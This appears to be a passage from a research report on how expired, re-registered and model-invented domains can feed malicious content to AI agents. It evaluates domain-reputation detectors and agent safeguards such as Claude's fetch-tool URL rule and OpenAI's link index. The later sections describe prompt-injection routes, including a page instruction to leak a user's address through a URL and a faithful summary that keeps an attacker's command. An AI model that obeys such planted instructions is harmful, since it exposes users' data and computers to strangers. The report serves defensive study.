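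With the threshold at 0.5, Notos detected 96.8% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.38% of harmless ones. But the harmless examples came from only the 500 most popular websites. When the researchers used the top 100,000 instead, detection fell to 80.6% and false positives rose to 0.6%. The larger list better represents the sites an agent would meet in an ordinary search. Some of the decline may come from incorrect labels, since about 5% of those 100,000 sites had been on a spam blocklist.

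In another test, the researchers trained Notos on data up to the end of July 2009 and gave it new records from 1 August. It scored 10,294 domains below 0.5, and 77.6% of them appeared on a public blocklist within 60 days. Flagging only domains that scored 0.15 or less would have excluded all the unconfirmed domains and missed only four of the confirmed ones.

Notos did not use a domain's registration record, so a misleading creation date could not affect its scores. Its tests used only the previous two weeks of DNS data. A deleted generic name stays out of the DNS for longer than that, so the old owner's addresses would have dropped out of the data before anyone could register the name again. Notos would then have scored the name mostly on its new hosting. That would have helped against a buyer who used servers known for malware, but much less against one who rented space from an ordinary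 hosting company. Scoring names on their hosting also penalised legitimate sites. Notos gave goldsgym.com, a gym chain's website, a poor score because its host also served many malicious domains.

### EXPOSURE

Bilge, Kirda and colleagues designed *EXPOSURE*, published in 2011, to work with less history. It needed a week of local DNS traffic for training and no record of which addresses had been involved in past attacks. Of its 15 features, four described when people looked a domain up, four described the addresses returned, and two described the wording of the name. The other five came from the time to live, which sets how long computers may store an answer before asking again. Criminals who run servers on hacked home computers often keep this time short so that they can replace a machine that goes offline.

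EXPOSURE's timing features depended on finding sudden changes in how often a domain was looked up. The system counted lookups per hour and scaled the counts so that the busiest hour equalled 1. For each hour, it compared the average of the eight hours before with the average of the eight hours after. It added up the amounts by which these differences exceeded 0.1 and recorded a change when the total passed 0.4. A rise in the average from 0.1 to 0.7 is a difference of 0.6, which adds 0.5 to the total and is enough by itself. A domain with one sudden rise, one sudden fall and no other activity looked short-lived, as the disposable domains that malware uses often are.

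The classifier was a decision tree, a series of questions about the features in which each answer determines the next question. On labelled examples that were not used in training, it detected about 98% of malicious domains, with false positives of about 1%. It also detected all 211 domains from a blocklist that the researchers had not used for training. In the main data it flagged 17,686 of 300,000 domains, and the researchers estimated that 7.9% of the flagged domains were harmless.

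Expired domains expose a weakness in how Bilge and colleagues prepared these data. To reduce the amount of traffic to analyze, they discarded every domain more than a year old, assuming that somebody would already have caught any malicious ones. They also used old domains as harmless examples in training. Their assumption was accurate for old domains in general, as security services rated only 40 of the 45,000 domains discarded for age as risky.

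An attacker may pick a domain because it is old, and a filter based on creation date would skip an old name bought at auction, even on the day a criminal took it over. Bilge and colleagues did not use the filter in a later two-week trial at an internet provider. That trial found 3,117 new malicious domains, but 2,821 of them were machine-generated names belonging to a single operation, so it provides little evidence about old names with new owners.

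### PREDATOR and screening at registration

Notos and EXPOSURE can score a domain only after people start looking it up. In *PREDATOR*, Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) used only information available when somebody registers a name. They reasoned that criminals need many domains to replace the ones defenders block, and that this need can be seen in how they buy domains. According to Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016), criminals often register names in large batches, with slight variations such as "home" and "homes".

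PREDATOR uses 22 features to identify malicious domains as early as registration, and the study covered 12.8 million .com and .net names, according to The Domains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016). Over five months of registrations, it detected 70% of the malicious names with a false positive rate of 0.35%. It had a lower detection rate than Notos and EXPOSURE, but often flagged names days or weeks before blocklists did. With more than 80,000 new names a day, a 0.35% false positive rate would mean up to about 280 harmless names flagged daily. Nick Feamster, one of the researchers, suggested that a registrar could delay a flagged registration while investigating it.

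PREDATOR could take some account of a name's past. *Early Detection of Spam-Related Activity* (Hao, 2014), an earlier account of the system, divides its features into those of the name, its life cycle and the batch in which it was registered. The life-cycle features distinguish a new name from one that has been registered before. How soon a name is re-registered may also matter. Lauinger and colleagues cite related research by Hao's group, which found that spammers tended to re-register deleted names sooner than other buyers did.

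None of this helps with a pre-release sale, as Lauinger and colleagues point out, because PREDATOR scores only new registrations.

Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) report in *INFERMAL* that the registries for .eu, .nl and .be similarly use machine learning to flag suspicious names before they become active. Registration in batches is still a useful sign of abuse, since one study of .eu traced 80% of malicious registrations to 20 campaigns. However, attackers may be able to avoid models that look for batches by spacing out their purchases over several days.

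Buyers of expired domains may also behave differently from the criminals these models are trained to recognise. Nosyk and colleagues studied newly registered phishing domains and found that each dollar off the price was associated with a 49% rise in malicious registrations. Registrars that let customers' software register names or open accounts automatically had about five times as many malicious registrations as those that did not. These findings fit buyers who want cheap, disposable names, whereas Sable Squirrel paid high prices for expired names at auction.

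The way researchers choose examples can also hide such buyers. To exclude hacked websites, Nosyk and colleagues counted a phishing domain as maliciously registered only if it was created within 90 days of its blocklisting. This suited their question about new registrations, and they accept that it misses some cases. A model trained on examples chosen this way would have no malicious domains with old creation dates in its training data, and could learn to treat an old date as a sign of safety.

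### What security companies add

Security companies can combine registration data with evidence gathered later. One detector from Unit 42 rates each part of a domain's WHOIS record, including the owner, registrar and name servers, by how often the company has found the same details in earlier abuse. A buyer with a bad record could therefore lower the score of a respectable old name. Privacy services weaken this method by hiding the owner. Knowing the registrar may not help much either, because GoDaddy and Namecheap, two of the largest sellers of ordinary domains, also handle the most re-registered ones, according to Infoblox.

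In its 2026 study of invented domains, Unit 42 used a broader set of checks. Its system looked up existing threat reports, visited each live page and took a screenshot, and passed the results to several neural networks trained to recognise malicious pages. It also compared the domain's owner, registrar and name servers with those the imitated brand normally uses. The page content comes from the current owner, so it is good evidence about an expired domain unless the site uses cloaking.

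Graph-based models extend the idea of bad neighbours by treating domains, internet addresses and name servers as points in a network and spreading suspicion from known malicious points to those connected with them. An expired domain could quickly become suspect if its buyer moved it to servers that also control malware. But if the graph keeps the old owner's connections, that owner's links to harmless domains and servers also count in the domain's favour.

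A score for a whole domain has another limit, even if the owner never changes. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, estimated that about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of domains distributing malware belonged to legitimate owners whose sites criminals had hacked. The owner, age and links of such a domain are all good, and blocking it also blocks the site's legitimate content.

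### A worked score

An old name's history can outweigh the warning signs. Suppose one in 100 of the domains an agent encounters is malicious. Before the model looks at any features, the odds that a domain is malicious are 1 to 99.

Each feature changes these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of malicious domains with that feature divided by the share of harmless domains with it. If 5% of malicious domains and 50% of harmless ones are at least ten years old, the ratio for that age is 5/50, or 0.1. A ratio below 1 makes the domain look safer, and a ratio above 1 makes it look more dangerous. The model multiplies them:

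final odds = prior odds × age ratio × hosting ratio × links ratio

Suppose a criminal registered a ten-year-old name again last week. The name has an ordinary hosting company, with a ratio of 0.5, and many links from established sites, with a ratio of 0.1. If the model uses the date anyone first saw the name, the age ratio is 0.1 and the final odds are 1/99 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 1 to 19,800. If it uses the current creation date, the name is a week old and the age ratio might be 10. The table compares these results with those for a brand-new name. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

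| What the model measures | Age ratio | Hosting ratio | Links ratio | Chance that the name is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired name: first-seen date, all links | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005% |
| Expired name: creation date, all links | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Expired name: creation date, old links ignored | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Brand-new name with no links | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 9.2% |

The first three rows describe the same domain, yet the highest estimate is more than 900 times the lowest. Switching to the current creation date is not enough, because the old links offset the increase in risk for a new domain (10 × 0.1 = 1). The resulting estimate of 0.5% is still below the model's starting estimate of 1%. If the software blocked every domain that scored above 5%, it would block the brand-new name and allow the expired one in all three cases.

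Multiplying the ratios assumes that the features are independent within each group of domains. Age and links are not independent, since a ten-year-old site has had more time to collect links. The first row therefore counts much of the old owner's history twice in the domain's favour. A decision tree does not multiply ratios and can learn that some features are correlated. But if nearly all the old domains in its training data still have their original owners, it will also learn to rate old domains with many links as safe.

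The ratios are wrong for an expired name. They come from comparing malicious and harmless domains in general, which age and links separate fairly well. The relevant comparison is between re-registered domains with malicious buyers and those with honest buyers. Both have an old first-seen date and may have old links, so the correct ratios could be close to 1. They could even be above 1 if criminals pay more for history than honest buyers do.

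To use the right ratios, the model has to detect that the domain has a new owner. The creation date shows this only if the old registration ended, so EchoLoc and other methods of detecting ownership changes rely on different signs.

### Domains that attackers leave to age

An attacker can also register a new name and wait. This costs only the annual fee, and after a year the name would pass a filter like the one Bilge and colleagues used. In the SolarWinds attack, which investigators uncovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The code contacted avsvmcloud.com, a domain created in 2018.

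An attacker can get past a filter for new names by waiting, but waiting does not give a domain the visitors or links that an expired name may already have. A model that also uses lookup patterns may detect a name that received no lookups for two years and then thousands in a day. An attacker can also buy an expired name at release and leave it unused until its new creation date no longer looks recent.

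### Google's policy on expired domains

A search engine's ranking is also a kind of reputation score, and links from other sites contribute to it. Website owners have long bought expired domains to exploit those links. In March 2024 Google added "expired domain abuse" to its spam policies, defining it as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value to users. Its examples include casino material on the former site of a primary school. Google may rank such a site lower or remove it from its results.

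Google's policy depends on the purpose and quality of the new site, so people may use an old domain for an original site that serves its visitors. This protects honest buyers but leaves a gap for attacks on agents, because a page that correctly explains a programming error and adds one harmful command may look useful to a ranking system. Google also cannot use the policy to remove a domain that nobody has bought yet, like the 36 that AIR found in search results, since there is no new site to judge.

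### Names with no history

A phantom domain is a domain name invented by a language model. When an attacker registers one, it has no past abuse, links or record of lookups. Unit 42 calls this a "zero-reputation bypass", because many security products have no data with which to judge the domain. Antonakakis and colleagues acknowledge that Notos also could not reliably score a domain with little DNS history, especially if its servers were new to the records too.

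Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, inexpensive language models and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At the highest setting, 43% of the addresses the models produced did not exist, compared with 35% at the lowest. Names that a model produces even at the lowest setting are the most useful to an attacker, because real users and agents are more likely to receive them.

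The number of names open to attackers is uncertain. Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, but its breakdown of the 809,455 non-existent addresses does not support that figure. About half were missing pages on real domains, and 39.5% were missing subdomains of real domains. Only 10.8%, or about 87,600 addresses, had an unregistered main domain, so there could be at most about 87,600 unregistered domains, even if each address used a different one.

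The company put the unregistered names on a watch list to see whether anyone bought them. On 8 March 2026 its system recorded a name resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered it on 31 March and used it for a fake shop that collected card details and identity numbers. The attacker had put the shop's files on a server before buying the name, so the shop could open the same day. In another case, an attacker registered a name 51 days after the model invented it and used it for a fake postal app.

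In these cases, attackers and language models arrived at the same names, but the attackers may have thought of them without a model. Adding "business" or "login" to a bank's name is an old trick, and one attacker registered such a name in April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's system produced it. Unit 42 doesn't report how many names on its watch list were later registered, or how many of those had honest buyers, so nobody can calculate the list's detection rate or false positive rate.

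Some phantom domains have also expired. Unit 42 noticed the bank name from April 2025 because somebody was registering it again, and it also recorded the re-registration of a name resembling a European bank's. Such names do have a history, though it may include criminal use.

A very recent registration is itself a warning sign, and both PREDATOR and Unit 42's own WHOIS detector can score a name on its first day. Unit 42 therefore overstates the problem when it describes a new phantom domain as indistinguishable from any legitimate new domain. But if the software has no other evidence and treats an unknown name as neutral, the attacker gets through. A rule that blocked every domain for 30 days after its creation date would have stopped agents from reaching either fake postal site when it opened. It would also have blocked honest new businesses and owners who had just re-registered a lapsed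 name.

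## Detecting that a domain has changed hands

Most new owners of re-registered domains are not attackers, so blocking every recently registered domain would block many harmless ones. Of the re-registered domains that Infoblox's customers looked up during one month of 2025, about 86% were harmless. A change of owner therefore doesn't show that a domain is malicious, but it does mean that evidence about the old owner no longer describes the current one.

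Registries know when each registration began and ended, but they do not publish that history, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) call a period in which one party continuously controls a name an "ownership epoch". They acknowledge that their method finds registration epochs instead, so it misses a sale if the registration doesn't lapse, and it treats an owner who re-registers a lapsed name as a new owner.

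### Signs of a new owner

| Sign | Changes of owner it can miss | Harmless events that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| New creation date | Private sales and auctions before deletion | The old owner registers the name again |
| Weeks without an answer | Private sales and auctions before deletion | A long technical fault |
| New name servers | The buyer uses the same DNS provider | The owner switches provider |
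| New certificate | The seller hands over the old key | Routine renewal |
| Changed content | The buyer copies the old site | A redesign |
| New registrant details | A privacy service hides them | A company changes its name |

A new creation date is the most reliable sign that a domain has changed hands, because the registry sets the date when a registration begins. But some registries do not make it available. According to Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server, and Germany's .de leaves registration dates out of its responses. Many RDAP servers also limit how many queries they accept.

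Where registration dates are missing, gaps in service can help show that a domain has changed hands. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recorded each day on which a name appeared in the zone file for its top-level domain (the registry's list of working names) or resolved in one of their own daily lookups. They treated an unbroken run of such days as one registration. They joined runs less than 80 days apart unless RDAP showed a new creation date or no registration.

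They chose 80 days because a generic name takes about that long to go through the whole expiry process. But many lapsed names are out of the DNS for only the last 35 days of that process, so a dropcaught name may leave a gap too short to count. For those names, the method depends entirely on RDAP. The researchers accepted this because they would rather miss some changes than report false ones. A defender might prefer a shorter threshold, since rechecking an unchanged domain takes little effort. Both approaches need data, and Muzammil and colleagues point out that many country-code registries, including those for .uk, .fr and .ca, do not publish zone files.

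A new owner who wants HTTPS usually needs a certificate, and certificate authorities record new certificates in public logs. *DarkDNS* (2024) used these logs to find newly registered domains, then checked that each certificate's date was within 24 hours of the domain's creation date in RDAP. This method can be quick, but it misses any domain whose owner does not request a certificate.

Certificates also change when the owner has not. Those from Let's Encrypt typically last 90 days, and industry rules will limit all public certificates to 47 days by 2029, so sites will need a new one about every seven weeks. To separate routine renewals from other changes, *DomainDynamics* (2024), a system that scores a domain at successive points in its life, compares the issuer, subject and dates of the latest certificate with those of the previous one.

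An old certificate does not show that the old owner still controls the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found more than 192,000 certificates that servers were still presenting months after the domains' registrations had ended, including 7,300 still in use after the domain was re-registered. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) describes how a hosting platform that creates and stores a site's key may also still hold a valid certificate after the site moves elsewhere.

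Changes in content are easy to detect but hard to interpret. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a daily crawl of tens of thousands of domains in which only 3% of script addresses kept the same content. Flagging every change would therefore produce constant alerts. A careful buyer could also republish the old site from a web archive and change a single command.

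Registrant details would often show whether a domain has changed hands if outsiders could read them. Registrars have hidden most of them since the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, and privacy services hide many of the rest. Lever and colleagues, using older data, traced clicky.info through eight sets of registrant details in eight years. Two of the changes came about six months apart, which suggests that at least one owner sold the name without letting it expire. The last registrant registered the expired name in March 2014, and malware was contacting it six days later.

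### Alembic

Lever and colleagues designed an algorithm called Alembic that finds likely changes of owner using only passive DNS, without registration data. They reasoned that a buyer rarely gets the old owner's servers along with the name, so a change of owner should alter where the name points, how often people look it up and who administers its DNS records. Alembic gets information about the administrator from the start of authority (SOA) record, which gives the domain's main name server and an email address for the person responsible.

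Alembic examines one date at a time:

1. It takes the seven days with recorded lookups closest before the date and the seven closest after it. If there are too few, the date scores zero.
2. It compares the internet addresses to which the name pointed before and after. The score is 1 minus the share of all those addresses that appear in both periods. If the name used addresses A and B before, and B and C after, one of the three appears in both, so the score is 2/3.
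3. It compares the daily number of lookups using a t-test. This produces a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing so large a difference if nothing had really changed. The score is 1 minus the p-value.
4. It compares the SOA records in the same way as the addresses, with up to half a point for the main name server and half for the email address.
5. It adds the three scores to get a total between 0 and 3. After doing this for every date with a recorded lookup, it ranks the dates.

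Suppose a domain moves to entirely new addresses (1 point), lookups fall sharply with a p-value of 0.02 (0.98), and both parts of the SOA record change (1). The total is 2.98. If the same owner had moved to a new hosting company, the total might be 1.8, with 1 for the addresses, 0.3 for ordinary variation in lookups and 0.5 for a new name server. But a domain whose owner reorganises everything in one week could score as high as one with a new owner. Alembic can also miss a sale if the site uses a content delivery network, because the network may serve many customers from the same addresses.

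The published test mainly shows how often Alembic had enough data to score a change of owner. Lever and colleagues calculated 764,681 scores for 11,564 domains and found 17,838 ownership changes for those domains in old WHOIS records. Only 4,543 of these changes (25.5%) fell inside a window that Alembic could score. They do not report a false alarm rate. Alembic also has the least data on obscure domains, and an agent may be the first visitor in months to look one up.

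Lever and colleagues recommend revising trust in a domain after detecting a change of ownership, instead of blocking it outright. For example, a firewall that has the domain on its allow list could move it to a category such as "unknown" until someone has assessed the new owner.

### How EchoLoc works

EchoLoc, which Muzammil and colleagues developed at Stony Brook University and Infoblox, first finds re-registered domains and then checks whether their websites are malicious.

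EchoLoc starts with a frequently updated feed of WHOIS records that covers all domain endings. When a name appears as newly registered, EchoLoc searches older records for an earlier creation date. If it finds one, it treats the name as re-registered by someone new, since the records seldom identify the registrant.

Visiting every such site would take a lot of resources, so EchoLoc gives priority to names that at least one Infoblox customer organisation has looked up since the re-registration. It sets the others aside until a customer looks them up. It skips names that Infoblox's threat records already cover.

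For each priority name, EchoLoc saves a screenshot and the page's HTML code. If the site is empty, it tries once more after a week. To avoid assessing thousands of near-identical pages, it uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar images. A clustering program groups the screenshots by these numbers, then makes two more passes with looser settings over any it could not place. EchoLoc assesses one randomly chosen site from each group and applies the result to the others. This cut the work by 55%, but one wrong result can mislabel a whole group.

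OpenAI's GPT-4o model then examines the screenshot and code of each selected site. It gives a threat score and a confidence score, both from 0 to 10, along with a one-word category and a short explanation. The prompt includes an instruction to consider whether the site could be harmless. Scores between 4 and 6 were ambiguous because both harmless and malicious sites received them.

The language model therefore does not make the final decision. Its output goes to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest also uses the screenshot's numbers and 15 indicators from the HTML code, such as deliberately obscured scripts and words like "casino" or "bitcoin". To train it, a security professional classified 2,000 re-registered domains by hand and judged 26% of them malicious.

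The researchers compared three sets of features:

| Features | Precision for malicious sites | Recall for malicious sites | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML code and screenshot | 0.97 | 0.83 | 96.0% |
| Language model's output | 0.84 | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged sites that were malicious, and recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious sites that were flagged. Using only the code and screenshot, the classifier missed about one malicious site in six. Using only the language model's output, it missed very few, but about one in six of the sites it flagged was harmless. With both, it missed about one malicious site in 20, and about one in 20 of the sites it flagged was harmless.

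### What EchoLoc found

The researchers ran EchoLoc for 32 days, from 11 July to 12 August 2025.

| Group | Domains |
|---|---|
| Registrations in the WHOIS feed | 144.6 million |
| Re-registered domains | 1.5 million |
| Re-registered domains that customers looked up | 66,000 |
| Of those, malicious according to existing threat records | 5,330 |
| Of those, newly classified as malicious | 3,841 |

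The two malicious groups total 9,171 domains, or 13.9% of the re-registered domains that customers looked up. That rate may not hold for re-registered domains in general, because EchoLoc did not judge the roughly 1.47 million that no customer looked up. It could also be too low for the domains that customers did look up. EchoLoc obtained pages from only 88% of the priority names, yet its harmless and malicious counts add up to all of them, so it apparently counted the sites it could not load as harmless.

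The definition of "malicious" matters more. Of the 3,841 newly found sites, 3,039 were gambling sites, 312 were adult sites and 308 were scams. For example, squirrel-run.com served a local golf club for nearly two decades and now offers an unofficial slot-machine app for Android phones. Such an app may infect a phone, but an agent that only reads the page may be unharmed. The study did not count pages with instructions aimed at agents.

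About 80% of the newly found malicious domains received about 100 lookups or fewer, while netdna-ssl.com received 2.25 million from 1,121 customers. It had belonged to a content delivery network, and many websites loaded style sheets and scripts from it. Muzammil and colleagues say it expired on 24 July 2025. This is probably the date of its release, because a .com name that expired that day could not have gone through deletion before the study ended. The new owner redirected visitors to sstik.ai, a site for downloading social media content without permission.

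The 2.25 million lookups include some from before the re-registration, so they overstate how many the new owner received. But after 24 July customers were still looking up thousands of the domain's subdomains, which suggests that websites were still requesting files. The new owner could have answered those requests with harmful code, although the researchers report only the redirect.

A smaller case is more relevant to coding agents. codinggear.blog used to host programming tutorials, and 195 customers looked it up during the period studied. It now redirects visitors through a Google advertising address to a changing set of adult sites, so a filter that checked only the first redirect would find only the Google address.

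EchoLoc found an average of 46,600 re-registrations a day. Infoblox later counted a similar 50,400 a day under generic endings, but its total rises to about 65,000 if country-code endings are included, as they were in EchoLoc.

The percentages differ much more, probably because EchoLoc's total includes records of existing registrations. Re-registrations made up 1% of registrations in EchoLoc's data and about 20% in Infoblox's later count. EchoLoc's total works out at 4.5 million registrations a day, whereas Infoblox's figures imply only about 325,000 new ones. EchoLoc's 1% therefore does not show what share of newly registered names had been registered before.

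### Adjusting a score for a new owner

A reputation model can use a possible change of owner without treating it as proof of an attack. Let c be the probability that the domain has a new owner. Let p_old be the risk if the old owner still holds it, and p_new the risk if a new owner does. The overall risk is then:

P(malicious) = (1 − c)·p_old + c·p_new

Suppose an old, respectable domain has a p_old of 0.1%, and a new creation date makes it 90% likely that the owner has changed. With EchoLoc's 13.9% as p_new, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 13.9%, or about 12.5%. With this adjustment, the filter in the earlier worked example would have blocked the expired domain, which scored at most 4.8% and got under the 5% cutoff.

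These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on p_new. Without gambling sites, EchoLoc's rate would fall to about 2.9%, assuming the malicious domains Infoblox already knew about had the same mix of categories as the new ones. In their 2017 data, Miramirkhani and colleagues classed 1.6% of the re-registered domains they visited as malicious.

| Assumed p_new | Risk if c is 0.1 | Risk if c is 0.5 | Risk if c is 0.9 |
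|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9% (all of EchoLoc's malicious categories) | 1.5% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| 2.9% (without gambling) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 1.6% (2017 data) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

With either of the lower rates, the domain would still get past the 5% filter. But when p_old is so small, even a weak suspicion of a new owner raises the risk a lot. If c is 0.1 and p_new is 13.9%, the risk is about 15 times p_old, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a new owner.

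The formula works only if the model keeps old and new evidence apart. Links and clean scans from before the suspected change belong in p_old. Only evidence from after it, such as the current page and servers, should affect p_new. If the old links also lower p_new, the model repeats the mistake the formula is meant to correct.

As the new owner builds a clean record, p_new can fall, but it should fall slowly. Lever and colleagues give the average gap between a domain's expiry and the first sign of abuse as about a year in their text and 888 days in a table. Either way, a 30-day quarantine would end long before the typical abuse began.

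For some decisions, the probability that a domain has changed hands matters more than the final risk. A bakery that takes over an accountancy firm's old domain is probably not malicious, but an agent still shouldn't send tax documents there. Before sending private data, the agent's software should check how likely it is that the intended recipient still holds the domain.

### Warning before the release

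A defender can sometimes act before a domain gets a new owner, because a deleted name spends weeks out of the DNS before anyone can register it again. A defender who checks a name under a generic top-level domain at least every 35 days will find it missing and can remove it from an allow list in time.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software, acts on this warning. A stranger who bought the expired domain used in a developer's email address could reset the developer's PyPI password, take over the account and publish a malicious update. This had happened to at least one PyPI project by 2022. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the checks it introduced in response.

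PyPI uses an outside service to look up the status of the domains in its users' email addresses. When a domain enters redemption, PyPI marks the address as unverified and stops sending password resets to it. It did this to more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025, about 1,500 of them in the first batch. PyPI chose an interval of 30 days between checks, the length of the redemption period, so a check should usually fall within that period. PyPI also says that it checks daily, which may mean that it checks part of its list each day.

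When an email address's domain expires, PyPI withdraws only the address's verified status, without trying to work out whether anyone intends harm. An owner who renews late can presumably verify the address again, so a false alarm causes little trouble. PyPI also advises developers to add a second address on another well-known domain.

PyPI does not detect the transfer of a domain that hasn't expired, because it assumes that both parties agreed to it. That assumption is reasonable for private sales, but when a registrar auctions an expired name, the old owner may not have agreed. PyPI could miss this change because the name may never enter redemption. Accounts active since the start of 2024 have some further protection because they require two-factor authentication at login.

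Maven Central, a public library of Java software, checks domain ownership only once. Whoever proves control of example.com can publish under the name com.example, and keeps that permission after losing the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that 4,842 of 31,853 such names, or 15.2%, dated from a domain registration that had since ended. In 214 cases, somebody had published software under the name after the domain was registered again. The publisher could have been an attacker, a previous owner who had registered the domain again, or a previous owner who had lost the domain but still had access.

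In the same study, domains linked to Maven Central tended to lapse shortly after a whole number of years, with the largest loss after the first year, so Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recommend rechecking ownership every year. An annual check of an allow list would eventually find most new creation dates, but by then a stranger could have held a domain for months.

### A link integrity system for websites

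Website owners face a similar problem with the outside scripts their pages load. Browsers already offer two protections. One compares a script with an exact fingerprint, which fails whenever the supplier updates the script. The other, the content security policy, checks only where a script comes from, so it still accepts scripts from a domain's new owner. The Link Integrity Management System (LiMS), a prototype built by So and colleagues, checks other properties, including the age of the domain's registration.

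When someone visits a site that uses LiMS, a small program in the browser intercepts each request and checks with the site's server whether to allow it. Another program tests the addresses in the background and stores the results, so the server can usually respond at once. If an address has failed any test, LiMS blocks it for every visitor and alerts the site's administrator.

The researchers propose seven policies:

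- The domain lifecycle policy blocks recently registered domains unless the administrator has exempted them.
- The ranking policy blocks domains below a chosen level of popularity.
- The threat intelligence policy blocks domains and internet addresses that appear in reports of past attacks.
- The dependencies policy detects a script that starts contacting a new outside address.
- The infrastructure policy blocks servers in unexpected places.
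- A reporting policy tells administrators when a script no longer matches its fingerprint.
- The core file policy looks for changes to the main files of publishing programs such as WordPress.

The lifecycle policy targets cases like one from 2022, when attackers re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading the service's script, and the attackers used it to steal card details. LiMS would have blocked the domain based on its new creation date alone, even on a site whose content security policy still allowed it.

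That policy would have missed the sale of polyfill.io, because the registration never ended. The dependencies policy might have caught it when the script began contacting googie-anaiytics.com. But the script behaved differently for different visitors, and LiMS tests addresses from a server, which may not receive the same content as a visitor's phone.

So and colleagues tested how much LiMS slowed down 450 websites sampled from the million most popular. On the first visit, it added 250 to 400 milliseconds to the typical loading time, depending on the connection. Later visits took about as long as they did without LiMS. The test did not include the time needed to run the policies, which LiMS normally runs in advance.

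They also examined whether the lifecycle policy would suit real sites. They took archived home pages of 85 sites from ten crawls over about 54 weeks and found the most recently registered domain that each page linked to. On 45 sites, no newer domain appeared. Most of the others added one only occasionally, usually for a new service or a temporary event. One site in the Dominican Republic, for example, linked to a domain that was 14 days old. An administrator could therefore block recent registrations and make a few exceptions by hand.

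This test shows that the policy would cause little disruption on most sites, but the researchers did not measure how many attacks it would stop. The clearest poor fit was kottke.org, a long-running blog that links to many other sites, where the age of the newest domain rose and fell without a pattern. An agent that answers open-ended questions is more like that blog than like an online shop with a fixed set of suppliers. It would meet new and re-registered domains all the time, and nobody could review each exception by hand.

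## Contextual filtering of pages and actions

A reputation score describes a domain, but the danger also depends on what the agent does there. Reading a re-registered tutorial site may do no harm, while running a command from it could give a stranger control of the user's computer. Contextual filtering means deciding whether to permit a page or action from the task, the source of the link, the content and the possible harm, and not from the domain name alone. Developers can divide the decision into four questions:

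1. Does the site fit the task?
2. Where did the link come from?
3. Does the content try to instruct the agent?
4. What harm could the next action do?

### Whether the site fits the task

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gate that limits Chrome's built-in agent to sites relevant to the user's request. The design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, although the first version tracked only the second group. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Neither the gate nor the critic receives the text of web pages, so instructions on a page cannot influence them directly.

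This works well against an attack that sends the agent somewhere unrelated, such as from a clothes shop to the user's bank. But an expired domain usually fits the task, because the agent found it while looking for what the old site offered. Hiding page text from the gate also prevents it from detecting that the site's content has changed. The golf club's domain, which now promotes a slot-machine app, would still look relevant to someone booking a round of golf.

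### Rules on link origin

Claude's fetch tool can open a URL only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or a search result. Anthropic introduced this rule to stop data leaking through URLs, the method used in ForcedLeak. If a planted instruction tells Claude to add the user's home address to a link and open it, the tool blocks the request because that exact URL has not appeared in the conversation.

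When the tool launched in September 2025, Willison (2025) pointed out that the rule could have been stricter, since it also accepted links from pages Claude had already fetched. The letter-by-letter attack he described in July 2026 relied on this permission, which Anthropic then removed. Anthropic's developer documentation still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source, so the change may not cover every product that uses the tool. Developers can also use an Anthropic setting to exclude addresses that appear only in the results of their own tools.

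OpenAI announced a similar protection in January 2026. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT checks whether the exact address is in an index of public pages. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds this index, so an address in it probably contains no user's secrets. If the address is missing, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user before opening the link. OpenAI says it asks for confirmation of every link to websites that have opted out of being catalogued. According to Parker, Chrome also restricts the addresses its model generates to known public ones.

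OpenAI considered a list of trusted domains and found it insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere. But its check does not establish that a page is honest, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a lapsed site can pass both companies' rules. Suppose a tutorial page was online from 2015 to 2025, and a stranger now owns its domain:

- If the search tool still returns the page, its address has appeared in the conversation, and Claude may fetch it.
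- If OpenAI's crawler recorded the address while the old owner ran the site, the address is already public, and ChatGPT may open it.

The new owner only has to put a page at the old address, which is often easy to find in a web archive. OpenAI does not describe removing addresses from the index when a domain changes owner.

The rules are more useful against phantom domains. Claude's tool rejects an address that the model has invented, and an attacker's new site would not match OpenAI's index until the crawler found it. The rules also make it harder for a page on an expired domain to extract private data through the fetch tool. However, a coding agent may have other ways to contact the attacker that the fetch tool's rule does not cover, such as running a command that sends a file.

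### Screening what the page contains

A developer can have a separate model read the page first and pass on only what the agent needs, as Claude Code does. Anthropic's *How we approach security* lists this among its protections against planted instructions, but a faithful summary can still include an attacker's command, as in the pyquestions.com example.

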